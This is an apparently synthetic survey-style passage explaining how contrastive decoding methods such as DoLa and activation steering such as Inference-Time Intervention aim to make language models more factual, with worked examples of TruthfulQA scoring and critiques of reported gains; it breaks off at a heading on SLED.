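# Contrastive decoding and activation steering as ways to make language models more factual

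## How a language model picks its next word, and how truthfulness is scored

Contrastive decoding and activation steering are two families of methods for making a language model state fewer falsehoods without retraining it. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Such models often give false answers in fluent, confident prose, which researchers call hallucination. Developers can reduce it with further training or by connecting the model to a search engine. Contrastive decoding and activation steering need neither. They leave the model's learned parameters alone and change its computation as it answers. Contrastive decoding takes the model's scores for the candidate next words and subtracts the scores that a worse predictor gives to the same words. Activation steering acts earlier, before any word has a score, and adds a vector to the numbers inside the network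 along a direction associated with truthful answers.

The best-known example of contrastive decoding for factuality is *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, which takes the worse predictor from an earlier stage of the same model. The best-known example of activation steering for factuality is *Inference-Time Intervention*, or ITI (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which shifts a few dozen small components of the network toward truthful answers. Both papers worked mainly with LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and reported large gains on a test called TruthfulQA. Interpreting those gains requires knowing how a model picks a word and what the test counts as a truthful answer.

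### From question to next word

Suppose a language model is given a question about the capital of Washington State and must produce the first word of the answer. It first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of a few thousand numbers. These lists then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. LLaMA-7B, with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and the 65-billion version has 80. The list of numbers at a given layer and word position is called an activation. The model uses the activation at the last position to produce the next word.

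A layer has two parts. Its attention heads work in parallel, and each copies information from earlier words to the current position, so that something about "capital" and something about "Washington" can reach the place where the answer will start. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the numbers that came in:

state after the layer = state before it + contributions of the attention heads + contribution of the feed-forward network

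Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into one score for each word in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 4 for "Olympia", 3 for "Seattle" and 1 for "the", their probabilities would be 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 percent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and a word that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as probable. A small change in the scores can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.

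In greedy decoding, the model picks the most likely word, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The common alternative is to draw a word at random according to the probabilities. The model does not go back to change earlier words. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, that when a method adjusts words one at a time, better choices after a wrong name may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

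### Reading a prediction from an earlier layer

Layers add to the running state without changing its length, so a researcher can apply the final output step after layer 10 just as after layer 32. The result is an early readout, also called the logit lens or early exit. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as the model's prediction if later layers added nothing more. Chuang and colleagues say this works without special training because the additive design makes the state change gradually from one layer to the next.

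Readouts from early layers tend to spread probability over many words, and later ones narrow toward the final choice, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes exceptions. In the illustration that opens DoLa, "Seattle" is probable at every depth, presumably because a city name fits the sentence, while "Olympia" becomes more probable only in the higher layers. Layer contrast is meant to exploit that increase. However, an early readout is only an approximation, and *PatchLens* (2026) warns that it shows what information an activation contains, which may differ from what the model later uses.

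### Missing facts and facts that fail to surface

A model can give a false answer because it never stored the fact, or despite having stored it. To tell these cases apart, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters short factual questions, six times each. They counted a fact as stored if all six answers were right and as missing if none was, and they set aside the mixed cases. They then repeated the questions about stored facts with altered prompts placed before them, and the models got between 4 and 24 percent wrong. Prompts containing planted errors caused the most mistakes, but some that only asked for factual and precise answers also caused them. After one of those, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

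Simhi and colleagues next tried adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text. Depending on the model and prompt, this corrected between 9 and 51 percent of errors on facts stored in the models, but never more than 3.2 percent of errors on facts missing from them.

Contrastive decoding and activation steering cannot supply a fact that the model's parameters lack. Contrastive decoding re-ranks words that the model already scores, and activation steering adds a vector that carries no information about a particular subject such as Greenland. When the fact is missing, they can at best push the model to decline the question. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct misinformation picked up in training.

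It matters how many of a model's errors concern facts that are stored in the model. Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's written answers on TruthfulQA with that of a probe, a small classifier they trained on the model's activations to tell true answers from false ones. The probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate. This somewhat overstates the gap, because guessing between two labels is right half the time, and a model writing free text has no such advantage.

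Much larger models seem to store nearly everything that researchers test them on. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could produce it when shown the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 percent. Without a reasoning step before the answer, the same models failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when asked in other ways. Part of that shortfall arises because the test for recall was stricter. A model had to answer all four differently worded questions correctly, while one success across two tasks was enough to count a fact as stored. The result still suggests that the strongest models store many facts they fail to recall. Letting the models reason first recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not state directly, which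 makes reasoning an alternative to contrastive decoding and activation steering.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a quiz question alone, it may well continue with another question, because quizzes on the web list questions one after another. Researchers therefore put a few questions with answers before the one they want to test. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to act as an assistant, on examples of requests and good replies and often on human ratings. Alpaca and Vicuna, which Li and colleagues also steered, are instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA.

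*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's creators, reports that base models score substantially below chat models of similar general ability. A method that raises a base model's score may be producing gains that instruction tuning would have provided anyway.

### TruthfulQA and its multiple-choice scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions target imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model is likely to produce because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, and discarded those it consistently got right. Larger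 models did worse in 2021, but that trend has since reversed. Lin and colleagues warn that a high score does not imply truthfulness in specialised fields. The questions also hardly cover obscure facts.

Every question comes with several true and false reference answers. In the multiple-choice version, the tester computes how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, rather than asking the model to pick a letter. As *TruthFlow* (2025) describes, this is done by adding up the logarithms of the answer's word probabilities. Each extra word lowers the sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage.

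Here is an invented question: what happens to a tooth left in a glass of cola overnight? Assume that the model's probabilities for four reference answers, rescaled to total 100 percent, are these:

| Reference answer | Status | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tooth is still there in the morning. | true, the designated best answer | 40% |
| The acid softens the enamel a little. | true | 15% |
| The tooth dissolves completely. | false | 25% |
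| Only the root remains. | false | 20% |

*CHAIR* (2025) gives the usual definitions. MC1 is 1 if the best answer outranks every false one and 0 otherwise. Here the best answer has 40 percent and the top false answer has 25, so MC1 is 1. MC2 is the share of probability that falls on true answers, here 55 percent. MC3 is the fraction of true answers that outrank every false one. Here the best answer does and the remark about enamel does not, so MC3 is one half. Testers average each score over all the questions.

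Papers sometimes define MC2 and MC3 differently. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together get more probability than the false ones, and MC3 as the proportion on which every true answer ranks above every false one. Under these definitions, the tooth question would score 1 on MC2 instead of 55 percent, and 0 on MC3 instead of one half.

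MC2 also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the summed logarithms squares the probabilities without changing their order, so MC1 and MC3 stay the same, but MC2 rises from 55 to 64 percent. Contrastive methods replace log probabilities with differences between log probabilities, which changes both the scale and the order, so a gain in MC2 without gains in MC1 and MC3 is weak evidence that a model is more truthful.

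The multiple-choice questions are also flawed. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 percent without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a new version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and form. They recommend it over the old one, although they found that models scored much the same on both. The tricks they worried about, such as choosing the odd one out, work only if the model sees all the options at once, so they are less of a threat when the tester scores each answer separately, as Chuang and colleagues did.

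### Open-ended scores, and the trouble with "I have no comment"

In TruthfulQA's main task the model writes its own answer. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raised. The joint score is the share of answers that are both. For the tooth in the cola, the scoring would go like this:

| Answer | Truthful | Informative | Both |
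|---|---|---|---|
| It dissolves overnight. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still there, with slightly softer enamel. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cola is a soft drink. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I have no comment. | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last answer gets full marks for truth because it makes no claim, but none for information because it tells the questioner nothing about the tooth. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would score 100 percent on truth. The standard prompt lists this reply as an option, and in the tests by Chuang and colleagues, unmodified LLaMA-33B used it on 38.1 percent of questions. Of the model's answers, 62.5 percent were truthful and 69.0 percent were informative, but only 31.7 percent were both. A rise in the truth score alone may mean only that the model refuses to answer more often.

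Li and colleagues compute the joint score by multiplying the truthful and informative rates, which for LLaMA-33B would give 43.1 percent instead of 31.7. The gap is much smaller for models that seldom refuse, but it makes differences of a few points between joint scores from different papers hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues' human participant gave truthful answers 94 percent of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 87 percent of the time. The best GPT-3 setting scored 58 and 21 percent.

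Human raters produced those figures. Most later work scores truthfulness with GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained on human verdicts, and informativeness with a companion model. GPT-judge matched the human verdict for 90 to 96 percent of answers. Li and colleagues compared the automatic judges with human raters and found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and slightly underestimated informativeness.

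Three other kinds of test recur. FACTOR shows the model a long passage and four possible continuations, only one of them factual, and checks which one the model gives the highest probability. TriviaQA has about 95,000 trivia questions with answers, and tests recall more than resistance to myths. Long-answer factuality scores, such as FActScore and the search-assisted scoring used with LongFact, split a long reply into single claims and check each against a source. As Huang observes, a model can therefore raise the fraction of its claims that are supported by leaving out the difficult ones.

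### The positions in dispute

Chuang and colleagues argue that correct facts become more probable in a model's later layers, so subtracting an early layer's prediction from the final layer's makes the model more likely to choose them. Li and colleagues argue that a small number of attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, carry the useful information, and that shifting those heads' activations in the right direction helps it reach the output. Sceptics say the gains are largely limited to the base models of 2023 and to TruthfulQA, and that neither method adds much to newer instruction-tuned models. The two methods may also correct different errors, in which case using them together should work better than using either alone.

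## Contrasting a model with a weaker or deliberately misled one

A language model has no built-in signal that a word it is writing is false. Contrastive decoding tries to get a usable one by comparing a large model with a small one trained on much the same text. Both have absorbed the text's popular misconceptions and stock phrases, but the large model has also stored rarer facts. A word that is far more probable under the large model probably reflects something only that model learned, while a word that is equally probable under both may simply be what people tend to write at that point. On this view, the small model's errors show where the large model's errors are likely to be, and the method needs no search engine or list of true answers.

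The comparison works well for at least one fault, repetition. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) scored different continuations of Wikipedia passages. Under the large model, repetitive text had an average log probability of −0.79 per word and the human-written continuation −3.20, so a search for the most probable text would choose the repetition. Subtracting the small model's log probabilities left 0.21 per word for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human text, so the human text ranked higher.

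### The expert, the amateur and the plausibility constraint

Li, Holtzman and colleagues call the better model the expert and the worse one the amateur. One of their pairs was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, two models from Meta with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. At each position in the text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Both models process the text so far and give every word in the vocabulary a probability.
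2. The decoder drops every word whose expert probability is less than a tenth of that of the expert's top word. This rule is the plausibility constraint.
3. For each word that remains, the decoder takes the logarithm of the expert's probability and subtracts the logarithm of the amateur's.
4. The word with the largest difference joins the text, and the procedure starts again.

In symbols:

score(w) = log p_expert(w) − log p_amateur(w), for words with p_expert(w) ≥ 0.1 × the expert's highest probability

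(Li, Holtzman and colleagues also kept the five best partial texts at every step instead of committing to one.)

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and a ratio ignores how large the two numbers are. That is why the method needs the constraint. Here are three invented candidates for the next word:

| Word | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Log difference | At least 0.06 under the expert? |
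|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 | yes |
| B | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 3.00 | yes |
| C | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 6.91 | no |

Without the constraint, word C wins even though the expert gives it a probability of only one in a thousand. Li, Holtzman and colleagues found this problem with a prompt about a person born in Honolulu. The meaningless string "NetMessage" had the largest difference in log probability in the vocabulary, 10.6, although its probability was three in a billion under the expert and far less under the amateur.

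The constraint also keeps the method from rejecting obvious continuations. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log difference is almost zero and, without the constraint, many bad continuations would score higher. No other continuation has even a tenth of that probability, so the constraint leaves "orn" as the only candidate. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues removed the constraint, a standard measure of resemblance to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

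With the constraint in place, word B beats word A, as intended. In the Honolulu example, the expert gave most of its probability to place names that had already appeared, and contrast instead picked the correct year, "1961", which had a probability of only 0.1. But once a word passes the threshold, its score depends only on the ratio, so a false word with word B's numbers would also win.

Most later methods therefore keep some weight on the expert's own preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, define contrastive decoding in this general form, which amounts to:

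score(w) = (1 + s) × log p_expert(w) − s × log p_amateur(w)

Here s sets the strength of the contrast. At s = 1, word B still wins and word C still scores higher than word A, so the constraint remains necessary. At s = 0.5, word A wins. The answer can therefore depend on s, which the user has to choose.

### From fluent text to factual text

Li, Holtzman and colleagues designed contrastive decoding for open-ended writing, where the most probable text is repetitive and random sampling drifts off the subject. They evaluated the output's variety, coherence and resemblance to human text on news, Wikipedia and stories, but not its factual accuracy. Human raters judged contrastive output more coherent than that of nucleus sampling, the standard method, 2.6 times as often as the reverse. One sample in the paper continues a passage about the 1991 game Sonic the Hedgehog for Sega's 8-bit consoles.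 The contrastive version stays on the subject but describes the game as an expansion pack to Sonic CD, which did not come out until 1993.

Contrastive decoding improves factuality only if the amateur makes the same factual errors as the expert and makes them more strongly. A smaller model may not do this. Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, because they had learned common misconceptions better. When the expert gives a misconception a higher probability than the amateur does, subtracting the amateur's scores favours the misconception.

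Results were sensitive to the choice of amateur even for fluency. A large size gap between the two models helped, but an amateur that predicted each word from only the previous two produced poor text, apparently because its errors did not resemble the expert's. In summarisation, where small models also do well, using a smaller summariser as the amateur gave worse results than using no amateur.

### Amateurs that hallucinate by design

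*Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) proposed induce-then-contrast decoding, which uses a deliberately misled version of the expert model as the amateur. The amateur is either a copy of the expert fine-tuned on non-factual text or the expert itself, given a prompt that elicits false answers. At each word, the decoder amplifies the expert's prediction and subtracts the amateur's. Because the two models have the same size and the same original training, they should differ mainly in factual accuracy.

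In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that induce-then-contrast decoding raised Llama-2-7B-Chat to ChatGPT's level on TruthfulQA and Mistral-7B-Instruct to GPT-4's. TruthfulQA suits this method unusually well, though, because it asks about popular misconceptions, and a model trained to state falsehoods is likely to produce them.

Huang notes that a deliberately weakened model may have lost ordinary language competence as well as accuracy, so subtracting its predictions affects both. Fine-tuning on falsehoods may also make a model less cautious. Suppose that the first word of a true answer has a probability of 0.5 under the expert and 0.2 under the misled model. The first word of "I have no comment" has a probability of 0.08 under the expert and 0.001 under the misled model, whose training examples contained no refusals. The refusal passes the plausibility constraint and is chosen because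 its ratio of expert to misled probability is 80, compared with 2.5 for the true answer. TruthfulQA counts this refusal as truthful, so the model's truthfulness score rises. Contrasting with an ordinary smaller model can also produce refusals, and Chuang and colleagues observed many when they tried it.

Some later methods disturb the model itself instead of retraining a copy. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) selects attention heads based on how strongly each one affects the model's predictions on right and wrong answers to the same questions. It then flattens the attention of those heads, so that each copies equally from every earlier word. The disturbed model keeps all its stored facts but is worse at picking out the relevant words in the text before it. The decoder subtracts the disturbed model's predictions from those of the original model.

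The gains came on tasks that depend on what the disturbance removed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sentence that best continues a passage, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 77.6 to 84.2 percent. In NQ-Swap, the passage supplied with each question names a substitute for the true answer, and a model scores by repeating the substitute. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 58.7 to 72.6 percent, which means it followed false passages more often.

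The effect on stored facts was smaller and less consistent. With Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, MC2 rose from 43.3 to 51.3 and MC3 from 22.4 to 25.9, but MC1, which measures how often the best answer outranks every false one, fell from 28.5 to 24.0. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model favors the factual continuation of a text, the same model gained one to two points.

Other successors differ in how they produce the errors:

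- SHICD builds its misled prediction from particular layers of the model, according to Huang.
- Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, argue that earlier methods deal only with simple hallucinations. They build a factually weaker model from hard negative samples, which are false examples that are difficult to tell from true ones.
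- *DHI* (2026) modifies the training objective so that a model learns to hallucinate from factual text, which saves developers from having to collect false text.

All three are meant to make the amateur's errors more realistic or easier to obtain, but none guarantees that the amateur differs from the expert only in its errors.

### What happened with models that process images

Researchers have examined the subtraction most closely in models that answer questions about pictures. These models often describe objects that are not there. The standard remedy compares the model's normal prediction with one made under worse conditions, so the same model serves as expert and amateur. Visual contrastive decoding corrupts the picture with random noise, while instruction contrastive decoding puts misleading directions before the question. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues) objects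 that disturbing the whole input adds noise of its own, and instead makes the weaker prediction from only the least informative parts of the image.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a test that asks questions such as whether there is a chair in the image. The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) measured how often the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" with and without contrast. On one set of images, the model said "yes" to only 39.2 percent of questions. Contrast with a noisy image raised that to 46.4 percent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too often, the same method raised the share from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

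When given a noisy image, the amateur model mostly answered "no", so subtracting its prediction pushed every answer toward "yes". Yin and colleagues obtained comparable gains by adding the words "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, which cannot improve the model's perception of the image.

They also traced some reported gains to the plausibility constraint. In one example, a model was asked whether an image showed a cell phone, and it gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent. Plain sampling would answer wrongly 8.8 percent of the time. The constraint removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the answer is always right. Any method that includes the constraint will therefore look better than plain sampling, even if its contrast does nothing.

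Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction treats true and false answers differently. They split LLaVA's "yes" answers to 9,000 POPE questions into correct and hallucinated ones. Contrast with a noisy image raised the score of "yes" for 96.5 percent of the hallucinated answers, and the average increase was almost as large as for the correct ones. If contrast removed hallucinations, it would have lowered the score mainly in the hallucinated group.

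Early readouts and probes suggested why. From the eighth layer on, a probe could detect from the model's activations whether the object was in the picture, fairly well even when the image was noisy and very well when only the instruction had changed. Subtracting one prediction from the other largely cancels the information present in both.

Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with a constant added to the score of "yes" for every question, regardless of the image. The best constant gave 86.86 percent accuracy, against 85.49 for unmodified greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because they chose its value after seeing the accuracy but ran the contrastive methods at a fixed strength. Even so, if the contrastive methods worked by correcting what the model sees, a constant that ignores the image should not match them.

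For written descriptions, they counted the percentage of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image:

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least informative image parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
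| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Each figure comes from 500 images, so gaps of two or three points could be chance. Greedy decoding still scored best on all three models, and it needs no extra computation. On LLaVA, random noise of about the same size as the contrast adjustment did at least as well as the real one.

*Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) offered an answer to this kind of result before the criticism appeared. It argues that noise is too imprecise because nobody controls which words it makes more probable. On this view, contrast can work only if it widens the gap between the hallucinated word and the right one, so the amateur has to be optimised to exaggerate the specific hallucinations. The paper concedes that meeting this condition does not guarantee success.

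Some of Bendre and colleagues' results fit this defence. Contrast with Huo and colleagues' more selective amateur boosted real objects more often than absent ones on all three models, by 3 to 10 percentage points. On the yes/no questions, it raised "yes" by about half as much for hallucinated answers as for correct ones. Contrast with a noisy image did not favour real objects in captions. A better-targeted amateur thus seems to provide some signal, but too little to beat greedy decoding in these tests. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that they traced the internal computation of only one model on one test, and they did not try an amateur optimised to hallucinate.

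This criticism applies only partly to text. Scoring TruthfulQA's multiple-choice answers involves no sampling, so a hidden switch to greedy decoding cannot explain gains there, but an indiscriminate shift in probabilities could. Ordinary log probabilities penalise longer answers, whereas the log differences that Li, Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text were positive on average, so subtraction can weaken or even reverse that penalty. If the length of reference answers is correlated with their truth, this would then appear as a change in truthfulness. Testing the induced-hallucination methods against greedy decoding, against random noise of equal size and on answers of matched length would show how much of their gain depends on the amateur model's specific errors.

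## Contrasting the early and late layers of one model

When the amateur is a separate model, it differs from the expert in more than factual knowledge. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B's predictions from those of LLaMA-65B, the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, fell from 51.2 to 44.0 percent. They suspect that the small model can already reason a little, so subtracting its scores removes some reasoning along with the errors. Smaller amateurs, down to 1.3 billion parameters, mostly did no better than ordinary decoding. DoLa instead uses a prediction read from an early layer of the expert as the amateur, so both predictions come from the same training and no second model is needed.

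### Why a late change might be a fact

Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-7B answer a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and the year of the award. At every word of the answer (Wole Soyinka, 1986), they compared the readouts of the even-numbered layers with the final prediction. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, the readouts nearly matched the final prediction from the middle layers on. For the name and the date, they still differed strongly in the last few layers. Chuang and colleagues infer that predictions for easy words stabilize early, while predictions for words that depend on a fact keep changing, possibly because the higher layers are still adding knowledge. If so, subtracting the prediction made before a sudden change from the final prediction should amplify whatever the change added.

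They checked the pattern on about 3,250 text examples in which annotators had marked the names. For each word, they recorded which layer's readout differed most from the final prediction. Layer 0 is the raw encoding of the latest word, before any layer has processed it.

| Layer whose readout differs most from the final prediction | Words in names | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 75.6% |
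| 2 to 18 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 20 to 30 | 59.3% | 22.1% |

For most words in names, at least one readout from the last third of the network was further from the final answer than the raw encoding. The count is noisy, as the paper notes, because the model read real text instead of its own output. It may have predicted a name where the text had none, or something else where the text had a name.

Older studies of BERT, an early language model from Google, similarly found grammatical information such as parts of speech in the lower layers and neurons linked to particular facts in the top ones. This evidence doesn't settle where a model gathers a fact, because the measurements show only at what depth the output changes. A model could gather the fact much earlier and turn it into a word only at the end. Later experiments tested this possibility directly.

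### How DoLa picks the next word

At each position in the text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model processes the text so far through all its layers. The decoder keeps the activation at the last position from each candidate layer. The candidates are the even-numbered layers within one range, such as layers 16 to 31 of 32.
2. The decoder applies the final output step to each of these activations, which gives one early readout per candidate layer.
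3. It measures how far each early readout lies from the final prediction, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and takes the readout that lies furthest away as the amateur.
4. It drops every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's (the plausibility constraint).
5. For each remaining word, it takes the logarithm of the final probability and subtracts the logarithm of the amateur's probability.
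6. It converts these differences into probabilities in the usual way, a step called the softmax.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions p and q by way of their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(w) log[p(w)/m(w)] + ½ Σ q(w) log[q(w)/m(w)]

Each sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The result ranges from 0, when p and q are identical, to log 2 (about 0.693), when no word has nonzero probability under both.

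Raising e to the logarithm of a ratio gives back the ratio. Steps 5 and 6 therefore amount to dividing each word's final probability by its early probability and rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

Take the capital of Washington State again, with invented numbers. The final layer gives "Seattle" 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.40, and the remaining 0.10 is scattered over words that each have less than 0.05. The constraint removes all of those. Suppose there are two candidate layers:

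| Prediction | Seattle | Olympia | All other words | Divergence from final | Olympia after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | |
| Layer 16 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.138 | 89% |
| Layer 28 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 57% |

(The divergences treat all other words as a single item.) Layer 16's prediction diverges more from the final layer's, so DoLa selects layer 16. The ratio for "Seattle" is 0.50/0.50 = 1 and the ratio for "Olympia" is 0.40/0.05 = 8. After rescaling, "Olympia" has probability 8/9 and "Seattle" 1/9. Ordinary greedy decoding would have chosen "Seattle".

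DoLa depends on the probabilities of true words rising more steeply between layers than those of false words, because it has no step that checks whether a word is true. For example, if "Tacoma", another city in the state, had a probability of 0.003 at layer 16 and 0.06 at the final layer, it would narrowly pass the constraint, and its ratio of 20 would give it 69 percent of the probability.

Chuang and colleagues changed two details for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. They gave words that fail the constraint a score of −1000 rather than minus infinity, because a single score of minus infinity would rule out a whole reference answer. They also left out step 6, because the results were better without it. On LLaMA-7B, leaving it out raised MC2 from 52.2 to 63.8 but MC1 only from 31.9 to 32.2. The unmodified model's MC2 was 40.6, so half of DoLa's reported gain in MC2 comes from leaving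 out step 6. That half is poor evidence of greater truthfulness, because MC2 depends on the scale of the scores.

### Gains on long passages and reasoning in 2023

Outside TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on three other benchmarks. FACTOR, which asks for the factual continuation of a passage, has a part drawn from news and a part drawn from Wikipedia. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8K supplies the arithmetic. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The figures are percentages correct, without and with DoLa:

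| Model | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

Fifteen of the sixteen comparisons favour DoLa, and this consistency is a better argument for it than the size of the gains, many of which are only one or two points. MosaicML's MPT-7B also improved on both parts of FACTOR (67.4 to 68.5 and 59.0 to 62.3), but its scores on StrategyQA and GSM8K barely changed. Using a smaller model as the amateur lowered StrategyQA scores for LLaMA-13B and 33B and left 65B unchanged, while using an early layer of the same model raised them for every size.

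DoLa can make individual answers better or worse. Asked when people officially signed the Declaration of Independence, LLaMA-33B answered 4 July 1776, and with DoLa it correctly answered 2 August. Asked about the effects of red shoes, the unmodified model declined to comment. With DoLa it answered that red shoes make it more difficult to hide, which the judge marked as false.

### How much the choice of layer matters

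The best range of candidate layers depended on the kind of answer. On TruthfulQA, the highest range worked best for all four LLaMA sizes (layers 16 to 31 in the 7B model and 60 to 79 in the 65B model). On FACTOR and GSM8K, the lowest range worked best (layers 0 to 15 in the 7B model and 0 to 19 in the others). Chuang and colleagues' explanation is that a TruthfulQA answer is short and depends on one fact, whereas a FACTOR continuation is a long sentence with many words that need no contrast with a high layer.

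That explanation is plausible, but it makes the long-text gains harder to interpret. In an 80-layer model, subtracting the readout of layer 10 amplifies everything the next 70 layers contribute, including grammar, topic and reasoning as well as facts. The user also has to choose the right range of layers in advance, which requires labelled examples of the task. Activation steering shares this requirement to some extent.

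DoLa chooses a layer from a set range for each word. To test whether this helps, Chuang and colleagues compared it with a version that always uses one layer, picked on validation data. The fixed layer scored higher in seven of the eight FACTOR comparisons, usually by about a point. On TruthfulQA, always using layer 30 gave LLaMA-7B an MC3 score of 40.0, against 32.1 when the layer was chosen for each word. Choosing for each word did better on StrategyQA at every model size and on GSM8K at every size but 13B.

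The researchers still prefer choosing the layer word by word because the best fixed layer can vary even within one dataset. For LLaMA-7B, it was layer 10 on one tenth of the GSM8K training questions and layer 2 on another tenth. Using layer 10 on the second subset lowered the score, while the word-by-word rule stayed close to the best result on both. The rule also needs only two to four trial runs to find a good range of layers, compared with 16 to 40 to test every layer individually.

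Picking a layer at random was usually worse than no contrast at all. On FACTOR's Wikipedia part, LLaMA-13B fell from 62.6 to 54.8 percent and LLaMA-65B from 72.2 to 67.2. LLaMA-7B was an exception and gained one to two points with random layers. These results show that a badly chosen amateur layer lowers accuracy, but not that the choice has to change from word to word, since a fixed layer did as well or better on half of the tests. Random layers may do worse because readouts at different depths have different scales, so switching between them adds noise to a sentence's total score.

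DoLa lowered the FACTOR scores of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 335 million parameters, from 41.0 to 22.2 percent on news and from 31.6 to 20.9 percent on Wikipedia. Guessing among the four options per question would score 25 percent. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ in knowledge. This would explain a lack of improvement, but scores below guessing suggest that the subtraction favoured wrong continuations. Chuang and colleagues also report that Autocontrastive Decoding, a similar method meant to make small GPT-2 models write varied and coherent text, increased hallucinations.

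Layer 0 is also a problem in some models. MPT-7B uses the same table of numbers to encode words and to score them at the end, so a readout at layer 0 mostly returns the word the model has just read. Chuang and colleagues left layer 0 out for that model.

### SLED: using the change across many layers

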